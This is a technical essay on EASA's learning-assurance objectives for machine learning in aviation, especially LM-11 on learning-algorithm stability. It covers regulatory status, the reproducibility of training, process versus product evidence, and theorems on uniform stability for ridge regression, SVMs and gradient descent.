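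If a buyer continues training the model on its own data, which EASA calls transfer learning, all the objectives from LM-01 to LM-15 apply. In the notation f = A(S, r), the bought-in weights are the starting point and thus part of A, while S is the buyer's additional data. The buyer can change S and train again, so the analysis is feasible, and it often takes little compute because the additional data set is small. EASA does not specify whether the analysis should also cover the supplier's original training. However, if the supplier releases a new version of the base model, the buyer's training procedure may give different results even though it is stable.

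LM-11 can also apply again after approval. In one of EASA's examples, an operator wants to use a function at a different airport from the one it was approved for. The developer collects data to suit the new conditions, and nearly all the learning objectives, including LM-11, apply again. The new approval is necessary because S has changed, and the change may be large. A pilot who knows the system from the first airport will expect it to behave as before.

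### Which texts bind

European aviation law consists of the Basic Regulation, (EU) 2018/1139, and the acts that the European Commission adopts under it. EASA supplements these with its own specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material, which are not binding by themselves. An applicant who follows an acceptable means of compliance can count on EASA to accept the result, but may use another method if they show that it meets the same rule.

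The concept paper ranks lower still. EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, and does not guarantee that following it will lead to approval. An applicant still cannot ignore it, because EASA may refer to it in an individual project. It may do so through a certification review item, for example, which records how EASA and the applicant will settle a point that existing rules do not cover. A company building a traffic detector could therefore face LM-11 in its own project years before any regulation mentions it.

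EASA also scales the objectives to the risk. Depending on the component's assurance level and the system's authority, an applicant must satisfy an objective with independent assessment, must satisfy it but without that assessment, or may decide whether to satisfy it.

The research behind the concept paper is not binding. Cima and colleagues state that their report creates no expectations about future approvals, and the MLEAP Consortium's report includes a similar disclaimer.

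EASA took the first step towards rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. Its title, according to Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), includes "Detailed specifications and associated acceptable means of compliance and guidance material". Adoption would thus move EASA's expectations from an exploratory paper into the second layer, but would not yet change the law. EASA wrote the proposal in response to the EU's AI Act, whose Article 108 obliges the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account in new aviation rules. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reports that the agency presents the proposal as preparation for future requirements on AI assistance and on teams of humans and AI.

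EASA's second proposal is to connect the AI rules to existing law, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gives 2026 as the planned date. EASA's terms of reference list many regulations to connect, including those on aircrew, air traffic controllers, aerodromes, ground handling, drone airspace and information security. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, but by September EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal. The delay may not trouble EASA much, since Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows the phase that includes this rulemaking running until 2027.

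The rulemaking is based on Issue 02 of the concept paper, so it keeps the substance of learning assurance. In statements to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA lists learning assurance processes, verification of performance and robustness, and monitoring in service. It also keeps two existing limits, excluding the most critical systems at first and barring models from learning during operation. EASA does not mention the stability of the learning algorithm in those statements. An applicant planning a training budget can expect some form of robustness testing for the model, but has less reason to assume that LM-11 will keep its present wording or that EASA will make it more demanding.

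Developers must introduce updates through a controlled change process. Every update that involves retraining runs A again, and a developer who has never measured how much retraining changes the model will have difficulty predicting the update's effects.

The consultation on the proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper ran in parallel with the rulemaking and ended on 12 August 2026.

EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and SAE International are jointly writing an industry standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. According to an August 2025 presentation (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), it covers only models trained by supervised learning that do not keep learning in service, and only design assurance level C and below. This matches EASA's initial exclusion of levels A and B. The standard does not cover information security or human factors, so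 a manufacturer will need other documents to address deliberate tampering with training data.

Publishing a standard such as ED-324 does not create a legal duty to follow it. ED-12C, the standard for conventional airborne software, matters in practice because EASA recognised it as an acceptable means of compliance, and ED-324 would need the same recognition. If recognised, ED-324 would probably matter more to engineers than the regulation it supports, because they would look to the standard to find out what an acceptable stability analysis contains.

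| Text | Position at the latest date given | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Regulation and the Commission's acts under it | In force | Yes |
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, but it reaches aviation products mainly through changes to aviation rules |
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024 | No, though EASA may refer to it in a project |
| NPA 2025-07 | September 2026: EASA's responses to comments outstanding | No |
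| Second proposal | September 2026: still to come | No |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | August 2025: scope and structure presented | No |
| Reports from the Daedalean and MLEAP projects | Published 2020 to 2024 | No |

### The same words in other rulebooks

A supplier outside aviation may claim "stability" or "robustness" under a different standard, where the terms may not mean what EASA means by them. The MLEAP Consortium compared EASA's terms with those of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. ISO and IEC use "robustness" for both a model's stability and its behaviour in adverse conditions, which EASA treats as separate properties, and they do not properly define algorithmic stability.

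Newer ISO/IEC texts use the word "stability" more prominently but do not fill that gap. The part of the 24029 series on formal methods (ISO/IEC, 2023) treats stability as one of four properties of a neural network, along with sensitivity, relevance and reachability. The draft of the third part defines it as the ability of an AI system "to produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input". This is model robustness, because the perturbations affect the input. A supplier could document it thoroughly and still lack the evidence a buyer needs for LM-11.

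The draft is also stricter than EASA about the output, because "invariant" means unchanged, or ε = 0 in EASA's inequality. That suits a classifier, whose label either changes or doesn't. For a detector that reports positions, a shift of a tenth of a pixel would count as a failure, so an engineer applying the definition would first have to decide what counts as the same output, perhaps by rounding positions to the nearest five pixels. Even then, a small shift can still count as a failure, since positions of 2.4 and 2.6 pixels round to 0 and 5.

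The AI Act uses yet another division. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. "Consistently" here refers to the level of performance, not to whether training is reproducible. A provider could retrain a classifier every year and keep its accuracy constant even though many individual answers change.

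In Article 15 of the EU AI Act, robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The Act lists redundancy, such as backup plans, as one way to achieve it, so a fragile model with a good backup could be part of a robust system. Under EASA's LM-12, a backup doesn't make up for a fragile model, because the applicant has to verify the trained model itself. For providers in Spain, the national agency AESIA has written a guideline on robustness that includes a self-assessment questionnaire.

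Article 15 covers altered training data under cybersecurity. It requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training set. EASA also deals with poisoning under information security, separately from LM-11. Separating deliberate errors from accidental ones makes sense because an attacker can choose the most damaging errors. In the ridge regression example, the same label error moved the slope three times as far at x = 3 as at x = 1, so an attacker would alter the label at x = 3, while careless labelling would affect both points. An algorithm that tolerates 300 random label errors may therefore fail with 300 chosen by an attacker.

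| Property | EASA | ISO/IEC | AI Act, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar model after changes to the training data | Stability of the learning algorithm | No proper definition | No term; data poisoning comes under cybersecurity |
| Similar output after small changes to the input | Stability of the model | Robustness; "stability" in the 24029 series | No separate term; adversarial inputs come under cybersecurity |
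| Sustained performance in difficult conditions | Robustness | Robustness | Robustness |

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) publishes a machine-learning handbook for space engineers, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A (ECSS, 2024). Like other ECSS handbooks, it gives advice and sets no requirements. It illustrates robustness to input variation, which corresponds to EASA's stability of the model, and separately the robustness of a closed-loop system driven by a neural network. In a closed loop, the network's output affects its next input, as when a network steers a spacecraft and then receives the new position as input.

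Even if a model is stable on single inputs, its errors can accumulate when its outputs affect its later inputs. Suppose each steering command adds an error of at most 1 metre, and 90% of the existing error carries over to the next step. The total error can then approach 10 metres (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). If 110% carries over because the vehicle's motion amplifies the error, the total can grow without limit, even though the network meets the same 1-metre tolerance at every step. The traffic detector avoids this problem as long as it only informs a pilot, but a system that steers away from the aircraft it detects changes its own next camera images.

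## Why reproducibility of training matters for a model that is frozen

EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* does not allow a component to keep learning in service, so an aircraft carries a single detector whose weights never change. Training with another seed, or with a few hundred different photographs, would have produced a different detector, but no aircraft will carry that one. If the installed detector has passed its tests, it is hard to see why a regulator should ask how detectors that were never built would have behaved.

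Statistics supports the objection. Suppose an engineer runs the finished detector on 30,000 independent test images and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 0.01% or more, the probability of finding no errors would be at most 5%. The calculation uses only the number of images and the number of errors, so the answer is the same whether the developer trained the network carefully or chose its weights at random.

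In *On Software Certification*, Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford (2010) made a similar case about conventional software, arguing that certification should rest on measurements of the product. They imagine a regulator who certifies baby walkers the way regulators certify software, by reviewing the manufacturer's development process, materials, test plan and test results. Actual regulators test the walker itself, for example by recording the force it takes to tip it over.

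*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes something close to that for machine learning. An authority sets an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs, and a statistical tool called RoMA estimates the model's failure rate without access to its weights. RoMA randomly perturbs an input many times, records the highest confidence the model gives to any wrong answer each time, fits a normal distribution to those scores and calculates how often they would cross a threshold. On collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, small enough for an exact calculation, its estimates were within 1% of the true values. Levy and Perl concede that the result depends on how the engineer samples the inputs, and that the scores do not always follow a normal distribution. Still, a regulator who adopted their scheme would not need an analysis of the learning algorithm's stability.

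### Evidence from the process

EASA's text on these objectives contains little argument beyond a remark about variance. The usual reason for examining how engineers made a system, as well as the system itself, is that testing has limits. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) write in *Software safety* that statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate failure rates of one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 hours. Software whose failure could be catastrophic must fail less than once in a billion hours, and they cite an estimate that a test to show this would take 114,155 years. Conventional standards therefore require more evidence about the development process when the consequences of failure are more serious. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, counts 28 objectives at level D and 66 at level A in DO-178B, an earlier edition of the American counterpart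 to ED-12C.

This reason is weaker for the systems EASA is willing to accept first. At level C, the corresponding figure is one failure in 100,000 hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 failure-free hours. A company could collect them by running a hundred cameras for 3,000 hours each, though this would be expensive.

Process evidence also has a weakness, which Habli and colleagues describe as a "large inductive gap" between a good development process and a low failure rate. Good methods do not necessarily produce software that meets its target, so a record of careful work supports a particular detector only if that kind of work reliably produces good detectors.

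The chance that a frozen detector is unacceptable despite passing its test depends on how often the training procedure produces acceptable detectors. Suppose an acceptable detector passes the developer's test 95% of the time and an unacceptable one passes 5% of the time. If the procedure yields an acceptable detector in 99 runs out of 100, a detector that passes has about a 0.05% chance of being unacceptable. If the procedure succeeds only half the time, that chance is 5%, about a hundred times higher, even though the test and its result are the same. To estimate how often the procedure succeeds, the developer has to know something about the other detectors it would produce, not just the one that flies.

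The objector can answer that this is an argument for a high success rate, which is not the same as algorithm robustness. A learning algorithm that always returns the sine rule is perfectly stable and fails every time. Stability makes the sibling models resemble each other, so testing a few of them provides some evidence about the rest.

Rushby describes another way to combine the two kinds of evidence, for conventional software. Call software perfect if it will never suffer a safety failure, however long it is in service. Then

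P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Process evidence lowers the first factor and testing lowers the second. Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect, set the first factor to 1, and typically demand enough testing to bring the second below 1 in 1,000. If they accepted that good process evidence brought the first factor down to 1 in 10, they would only need enough testing to bring the second down to 1 in 100. Aviation does the opposite and relies entirely on the process. Rushby doubts that the process is enough. From the record of incidents, he estimates that level A may bring the chance of imperfection down only to about 1 in 10,000, with extensive system testing providing the remaining reduction in risk.

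The formula offers little help with a camera detector. No developer would expect a network that processes images to be perfect, so the first factor is 1, as in the nuclear case, and the evidence has to come from the tests. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) concludes that assurance for learned systems will need statistical arguments about the failures that remain.

A better defence of process evidence is that it makes test results believable. Habli and colleagues, despite their criticism, want to know whether the testing team was independent of the designers and whether it generated its test cases systematically. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) extends this to learned models, with separate arguments for the data and the learning process alongside the verification of the model. An assessor needs such records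 to know, for example, that no test image was in the training set. The records of a single training run are enough to check this, so the defence does not require training a second detector.

Other researchers defend process evidence by arguing that the requirements for a learned component lie partly in its data. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, argue that a specification must now cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (2023) proposes verifying the training data, the training process and the model together. The baby walker example partly supports them. Wassyng and colleagues point out that the tipping tests would not have revealed whether a child in the walker would fall down the stairs. A product test covers only the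 dangers its designers thought of, and nobody can list every scene a detector will meet. Examining the training data may reveal that a kind of scene is missing. Retraining on slightly altered data is less likely to reveal the gap, because the altered sets usually lack the same kind of scene.

In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand and Dubois (2023) derive theoretical guarantees for a vision-based landing system from how developers build models, but they base the certification argument on a statistical verifier that works for any model.

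### Repeating a run and reproducing a result

A developer who has to show that training is reproducible may hand over an archive containing the data, the code, the seed and a description of the hardware. If the assessor reruns the training and gets the delivered detector bit for bit, she has established exact repeatability. She then knows that the developer supplied the right files and that the detector came from these photographs, but repeating the run won't tell her what a different seed or a slightly different set of photographs would have produced.

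Repeating a training run exactly takes effort, because parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time and so round the sums differently. Training often uses single-precision numbers, which hold only about seven digits, so these differences start out much larger than in double precision.

The order of a sum is only one source of variation. A software library may time several methods of computing the same layer and pick the fastest, and each method rounds differently. Parallel processes that load images may deliver them in a different order, so one photograph gets the random crop meant for another, even with the same seed. A new processor may divide the sums into different blocks. Developers can usually force a fixed order and fixed methods on one machine, which slows training somewhat, but the result may still change on another machine.

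Whether such differences matter depends on whether training enlarges or shrinks them. If each step enlarged a discrepancy by 0.1%, an error in the seventh digit would grow to the size of the weights after roughly 16,000 steps. In ridge regression, gradient descent with a suitable step size shrinks discrepancies because the loss has a single lowest point. Two runs on different machines might end with w = 0.5000001 and w = 0.4999999. The training is then reproducible for any practical purpose, though not exactly repeatable.

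Exact repeatability is still useful. It lets investigators recreate a detector after an accident, and it lets anyone measuring reproducibility change one thing at a time. Suppose two runs with nothing changed disagree on 2% of images, and replacing 300 photographs gives a disagreement of 2.1%. Most of that disagreement would have occurred without replacing the photographs, but a developer who never did the unchanged run would wrongly attribute it to the data.

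### Retraining after approval

Training can happen more than once even when each deployed model is frozen, so the objection's assumption that it happens only once does not always hold. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), describes a routine in which developers collect data in service and, after a set period or number of operations, replace the frozen model with a newly trained frozen model.

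The table below condenses EASA's list of the objectives that apply again after four kinds of change. Where an entry is "no", the developer may rely on evidence from the earlier approval.

| Work for the developer | New airport or control centre | New function, such as detecting drones | New version of the training software | New onboard computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect, label and prepare data | Again | Again | No | No |
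| Specify the architecture and the limits for training (LM-01, LM-02) | No | Again | Again | No |
| Show that training is reproducible (LM-07) | Again | Again | Again | No |
| Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm (LM-11) | Again | Again | Again | No |
| Verify the trained model's stability and robustness (LM-12, LM-13) | Again | Again | Again | No |
| Verify the inference model's stability and robustness (IMP-09, IMP-10) | Again | Again | Again | Again |

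LM-07 and LM-11 become relevant again whenever the developer is likely to retrain, even on the same photographs. The limits in LM-02 still apply to a detector for a new airport, so it has to meet the levels of variance and robustness that the developer set for the old one.

Retraining also raises the question of what experience with the old detector is worth. Whenever the new detector gives a wrong answer, either the old one was wrong too or the two disagree. Hence

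new error rate ≤ old error rate + disagreement rate

If the old detector was wrong on 0.5% of images in service and the new one disagrees with it on 0.1% of the same kind of images, the new one is wrong on at most 0.6%. If they disagree on 5%, the bound rises to 5.5%, and the service record is almost useless as evidence about the new detector.

However, the developer can measure that disagreement after retraining by running both detectors on the same images. This does not require a general property of the learning algorithm, and the developer has to verify the new detector in any case. The objection therefore applies to the new frozen model as it did to the old one.

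Knowing the algorithm's stability helps the developer interpret the comparison. Suppose an update for a second airport changes 3% of the answers at the first. If retraining on the old data with a new seed changes 2.8%, the new photographs account for little of the shift, and engineers would waste time searching them for the cause. If a new seed changes only 0.1%, the photographs are probably responsible. The developer can also estimate before an update how much of the earlier evidence will probably still apply afterward. These are good reasons to measure reproducibility, but they concern planning and diagnosis more than the safety of the detector on board.

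### Variance as a sign of overfitting

EASA justifies the reproducibility requirement by the trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose a developer could train many detectors on different samples of photographs, and let f̄(x) be their average answer for image x. If y is the true position of the aircraft, then

average squared error = (f̄(x) − y)² + average of (f(x) − f̄(x))²

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Suppose the aircraft is at pixel 100 and four detectors from a flexible model family place it at 96, 98, 102 and 104. Their average is 100, so the bias is zero, and the variance is 10. Four detectors from a simpler family all place it at 103. Their squared bias is 9 and their variance is zero, so their average squared error is slightly lower, and they are perfectly reproducible. EASA allows an applicant to choose the simpler family, despite its higher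 bias, if it meets the performance requirements.

For two detectors trained independently, the average squared gap between their answers is exactly twice the variance, or 20 pixels squared for the flexible family. An engineer can therefore estimate the variance from pairs of detectors without knowing where any aircraft is. If two detectors give yes-or-no answers, exactly one is wrong wherever they disagree, so a disagreement rate of 10% means that at least one has an error rate of 5% or more. Poor reproducibility thus proves, without any labelled test images, that the algorithm produces detectors that make errors.

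Poor reproducibility doesn't prove that the errors come from overfitting. Changing the seed alone can lead training to different low-loss regions, and a less flexible network may not prevent that. Good reproducibility proves even less, since the four detectors at 103 agree perfectly and are all wrong. The deployed detector may be the one that reported 98, which is closer to the truth than the result from any detector in the simpler family. Variance describes the family of detectors on average, whereas a test measures the deployed detector's errors, including any caused by overfitting.

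The argument is stronger at the point in development where EASA makes it, when the developer is choosing a model family. There is no final detector yet and the test set is still held back, so a family whose members disagree widely is a risky choice. Once the developer has a final detector with a good test result, the outcome of that choice is known.

### The best of many candidates

Developers usually train more than once. Suppose a developer trains 20 detectors that all have a true error rate of 1%, and tests each on the same 1,000 images. On average, a detector makes ten errors. If the detectors err independently, the best of the 20 will typically make about five, and the developer will report an error rate of 0.5% for a detector that is no better than the others. With 10,000 images, the lowest measured error rate would be around 0.8%.

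This overestimate depends on the instability of the learning algorithm, because the more the 20 detectors differ, the more the best score can be due to luck. If the detectors were nearly identical, they would make their errors on the same images and have nearly equal scores, so choosing the best would do no harm.

But the developer can remove the problem without making the algorithm more stable. It is enough to choose on the validation set and keep the test set for the winner. If that is impossible, a correction for the number of candidates costs surprisingly little. For k candidates and n test images, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality, with an allowance for the choice) holds with 95% confidence:

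true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √[ln(k/0.05) / (2n)]

For 10,000 images, the margin is 1.2 percentage points with one candidate and 1.7 with 20. The correction fails only if the developer conceals some candidates or loses count of them. An assessor therefore has good reason to ask for a complete log of training runs. Such a log is the kind of process evidence that Habli and colleagues defend, and it requires no stability analysis.

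### A model that nobody will retrain

The objection is strongest when a developer promises never to retrain the detector and a separate team tests it once on a very large set of new images that represent its operating conditions well. The test then measures any overfitting, and selection cannot have inflated the score. The success rate of the training procedure also matters much less. If the test passes only one in 10,000 unacceptable detectors, the chance that a detector that passes is unacceptable is about one in a million for the reliable procedure in the earlier example and one in 10,000 for the erratic one. The second chance is still a hundred times the first, but both are small.

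Even a large test barely covers the rarer parts of the operational design domain. If low sun with haze makes up 0.1% of conditions, 30,000 test images will include about 30 such scenes. A detector that gets all 30 right could still be wrong on up to 9.5% of such scenes in service, at 95% confidence. More generally, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) states that no finite test set can certify correct behaviour over a complete and potentially large input space.

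Retrained detectors can help here, because comparing their outputs requires no labels. Suppose the developer trains ten and runs them on thousands of unlabelled haze images. If they split five to five on whether an image contains an aircraft, the training data did not settle the answer, so it depended on chance in training. The detector on board may still be right, but the engineers now know which images to label first. Agreement among the ten is weaker evidence, because they learned from much the same photographs and may make the same mistakes. If the team can collect and label a few thousand more haze images, it will learn more from those than from ten extra training runs.

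For such a detector, algorithm robustness is a way of finding weak spots where labelled images are scarce, and the safety case could be made without it. But EASA's LM-11 makes no exception for models that will never be retrained. The developer may also find it hard to keep the promise not to retrain. If pilots report that the detector misses gliders against snow, the obvious remedy is to add photographs of this and train again.

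## What learning theory proves about stable learning algorithms

An applicant could base the analysis for LM-11 on a theorem about the training method. Theorists have studied how changes to the data affect training since the 1970s, mainly because a stable algorithm's error on its training set is a good estimate of its error on new data. Their theorems give usable numbers for simple models, but for deep networks they rest on assumptions that ordinary training violates.

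### From one removed example to errors on new data

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, introduced the version of uniform stability that most later work builds on. A learning algorithm has uniform stability β if removing any one example from any training set changes the loss on any input by at most β:

|ℓ(f_S, z) − ℓ(f_S∖i, z)| ≤ β for every S, i and z

Here f_S is the model trained on S, f_S∖i is the model trained without the i-th example, and z is any labelled example. Replacing an example means removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most 2β.

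Replacing one training photograph with a fresh one from the same source shows why stability limits the gap between training error and true error. Before the swap, the model has not seen the fresh photograph, so its loss on that photograph is, on average, the true error. After the model is retrained with the fresh photograph, this loss is, on average, the training error. The average gap therefore equals the average change in loss on that photograph, which stability limits to 2β.

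That settles the average over all the training sets a developer might have collected, but the developer has only one. The second half of the proof asks how far the gap can move if one training example changes. The true error moves by at most 2β. The training error moves by at most 2β + M/n, where M is the largest possible loss, because the swapped example itself contributes up to M/n. McDiarmid's inequality then applies. It states that a quantity which depends on n independent draws, none of which can shift it by more than c, exceeds its average by more than c√(n·ln(1/δ)/2) with probability at most δ. Putting in c = 4β + M/n gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

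true error ≤ training error + 2β + (4nβ + M)·√(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

For n = 10,000 examples, M = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is about 0.015, and everything depends on β:

| β | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 |
| 0.0001 (1/n) | 0.076 |
| 0.001 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 (1/√n) | 6.1 |

The loss never exceeds 1, so a limit of 6.1 adds no information. If β shrinks only as fast as 1/√n, as in the last row, the limit stays at about 6.1 however many photographs the developer collects.

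The first row matches what a test set of 10,000 images would give, because an algorithm with β = 0 ignores its training data, so those data can serve as a test set. Even in the second row, the theorem requires about 576,000 training examples to bring the gap down to one percentage point, whereas a separate test set needs only about 23,000. This supports EASA's advice to rely on a large test set for LM-04.

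Later proofs give smaller limits for the last row. McDiarmid's inequality allows for the worst case, in which all 10,000 examples push the gap in the same direction, but their effects are in fact only weakly correlated. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2018) replaces the old limit with 8√((2γ + 1/n)·ln(8/δ)), where γ is the change in loss when one example is replaced. With γ = 0.02, which is what β = 0.01 guarantees, this gives 4.1 instead of 6.1. Feldman and Vondrak also proved that the average squared gap is at most 16γ² + 2/n, so a typical gap is no more than about 0.08. Converting this to a statement with 99% confidence in the usual way, with Chebyshev's inequality, raises the limit to 0.81.

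A year later Feldman and Vondrak (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, found a limit that shrinks almost as fast as theory permits, and Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, shortened the proof and removed a logarithmic factor. Their limit is a constant times

γ·ln(n)·ln(1/δ) + M·√(ln(1/δ)/n)

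With a constant of 1, the bound in the example would be 0.87, and the constants in the proof are much larger. These results describe how the bound behaves as n grows, and at 10,000 examples they still certify nothing. The bound can't be improved much, because *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) proves that some uniformly stable algorithms have a gap of order γ + M/√n. *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (2021) gets a faster rate, of order log n/n, but it bounds a different quantity, which is how much worse the trained model is than the best one in its family.

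An algorithm can have a small gap between training error and true error without being stable. The majority rule has a small gap, but changing one label in a nearly tied training set reverses all its answers. A good test result is therefore no evidence for LM-11, even though evidence for LM-11, together with a low training error, would in principle predict a good test result.

### Why a penalty makes training stable

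Bousquet and Elisseeff's more practical contribution was to show that many algorithms have a small β. These algorithms choose the model g that minimises

average loss on S + λ‖g‖²

where ‖g‖ measures the size of the model. For a linear model it is the length of the list of weights. (Ridge regression is of this type, although the earlier example added the penalty to the sum of the losses and not to their average.)

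Removing one example changes the average loss by only a small amount, of order 1/n. The penalty bends the whole objective into a bowl, and the larger λ is, the steeper the sides. A small push on a steep bowl hardly moves its lowest point. If the loss changes by at most σ when the model's output changes by 1, and no input is longer than κ, the lowest point moves by at most σκ/(2λn). That shift changes any output by at most κ times as much, and any loss by σ times as much again, so

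β ≤ σ²κ² / (2λn)

The proof needs a convex loss, meaning one whose graph never curves downwards.

A support vector machine, a classifier that fits a boundary between two classes, illustrates how useful this is. It gives each image a score whose sign determines the class. Uniform stability is not useful for yes-or-no answers, so Bousquet and Elisseeff apply it to the score. Their loss is 1 for a score with the wrong sign, 0 for a correct score of at least 1 in size, and between 0 and 1 for correct scores nearer zero. With σ = κ = 1, n = 10,000 and λ = 0.5, the formula gives β ≤ 0.0001 and a gap of at most 0.076. With λ = 0.01, it gives β ≤ 0.005 and a gap of at most 3.1.

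At λ = 0.5, the stronger penalty keeps every score between −1 and 1, so the loss counts nearly every training image as at least partly wrong. The training error is therefore high, although it is a reliable guide to the true error.

Modern networks are at the other extreme, since developers often train them until they fit every training label. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong at random and the network learns them all. Its training error is zero, but its error on new labels from the same source must be at least 10%. The average gap is then at least 0.1, and since it can't exceed 2β, β is at least 0.05. An algorithm that memorises noisy labels is therefore not uniformly stable to any useful degree, and a better proof can't change that.

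A learning algorithm can be stable on average even if it reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones. The nearest-neighbour rule does this by giving a new image the label of the most similar training image. Removing one of 10,000 training photographs can change the answer only for images to which that photograph was the nearest. Bousquet and Elisseeff mention a symmetry argument which shows that the answer for a randomly chosen image changes with probability at most 1 in 10,000. They call this kind of stability hypothesis stability. It averages the size of the change in loss over training sets and inputs instead of taking the worst case. For yes-or-no answers with a loss of 0 or 1, this average is exactly the expected disagreement rate between the models trained with and without the example.

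The weaker property gives a weaker guarantee. If removing one of 10,000 training examples changes the answer with probability 1 in 10,000, then at 99% confidence the true error is within about 0.19 of the leave-one-out error. Measuring the leave-one-out error requires training 10,000 times, each time without one example, and testing on the example left out. For a network that takes a day to train, that is 27 years of computing.

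Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues (2004), in *Statistical Learning*, proved that for algorithms that only minimise training error, a form of stability is necessary and sufficient for consistency, meaning that the model approaches the best in its family as the data grow. This gives some theoretical support for EASA's practice of treating stability and generalisation together, at least in the limit of unlimited data.

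### Gradient descent and what deep networks break

The theorem on penalties describes the exact minimum of the objective, which developers of neural networks never reach. They stop after a finite number of gradient steps, and the result depends on a random order of examples. The 2002 definitions cover only deterministic algorithms. *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2005) extended them to algorithms that make random choices, and *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) analysed the gradient steps themselves.

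They imagine two training runs with the same seed on two training sets that differ in one example, and track the distance between the two lists of weights. Both runs start from the same point, so the distance is zero. At each step the algorithm picks one example. With probability 1 − 1/n it picks one that the two sets share. If the loss is convex and smooth and the step is small enough, such a step cannot increase the distance. With probability 1/n it picks the example that differs, and then each run may move its own way by at most ηG, where η is the step size and G is the largest possible gradient. On average, then, a step adds at most 2ηG/n to the distance. The loss changes by at most G per unit of distance, so after T steps

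β ≤ (2G²/n) · (η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T)

Here β bounds the change in loss, averaged over random seeds, when one training example is replaced. With n = 10,000, G = 1 and a constant step size of 0.01, one pass through the data gives β ≤ 0.02 and ten passes give β ≤ 0.2. After fifty passes the bound reaches 1 and no longer guarantees anything. If the loss is strongly convex, as it is with a penalty on large weights, each step that uses the same example in both runs brings them closer together, and the bound no longer depends on how long training lasts.

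A network's loss is not convex, and there a shared step can push the two runs apart. If K is the smoothness constant (the most the gradient can change per unit of distance), a step can multiply the distance by up to 1 + ηK. Hardt and colleagues rescue a bound with two ideas. The algorithm usually takes many steps before it meets the changed example at all, since the chance of meeting it within the first m steps of a pass is only m/n. And they require the step sizes to shrink at least as fast as c/t, where t counts the steps, so that by the time the runs differ the steps have become small. The result is

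β ≤ (1 + 1/(Kc))/(n − 1) · (2cG²)^(1/(Kc+1)) · T^(Kc/(Kc+1))

For losses between 0 and 1, n = 10,000, G = c = 1 and ten passes through the data, this comes to 0.09 if K = 1 and 4.1 if K = 10. Nobody knows K for a camera detector, and for many networks it doesn't exist. The small network in an earlier example used the function max(0, x), whose gradient jumps at zero.

The condition on step sizes is just as far from practice. With c = 1, the hundred-thousandth step would have to be 100,000 times smaller than the largest first step allowed. Hardt and colleagues used constant steps when they trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Their theorems also leave out momentum, a common addition that carries part of each step over into the next. For non-convex training on the whole dataset at once, they could not prove any reasonable stability. The limit G is the easiest assumption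 to satisfy, because a developer can clip any gradient that is too long. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, also helps because it replaces K with K − μ in the theorem, where μ is the decay rate.

If a stability theorem doesn't apply to a network, that isn't evidence that the network is unstable. When Hardt and colleagues replaced one training example and kept the same random seed, the distance between the two runs' weights grew more slowly than the number of training steps. This held even where their theory allowed exponential growth, and they describe their bounds as pessimistic.

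Ten years of further work have not closed the gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that uniform stability may be too strong a condition for large non-convex models. According to *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026), the usual bounds typically guarantee nothing once training steps far outnumber examples. Training on one example per step reaches that point within a few dozen passes through the data, whereas with batches of 100 the number of steps only equals the number of examples after 100 passes. The paper instead studies when the network with the smallest weight norm that fits the data perfectly is stable. Its results help a developer understand the structure of stable networks, but ordinary training does not necessarily find the minimum-norm one.

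Other recent papers study different networks or training methods. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) covers networks in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. Its review of the classical results still lists the c/t condition for non-convex losses. *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss-Newton in Overparameterized Models* (2025) gives stability bounds for deep networks, but only for a training method that also uses the curvature of the loss.

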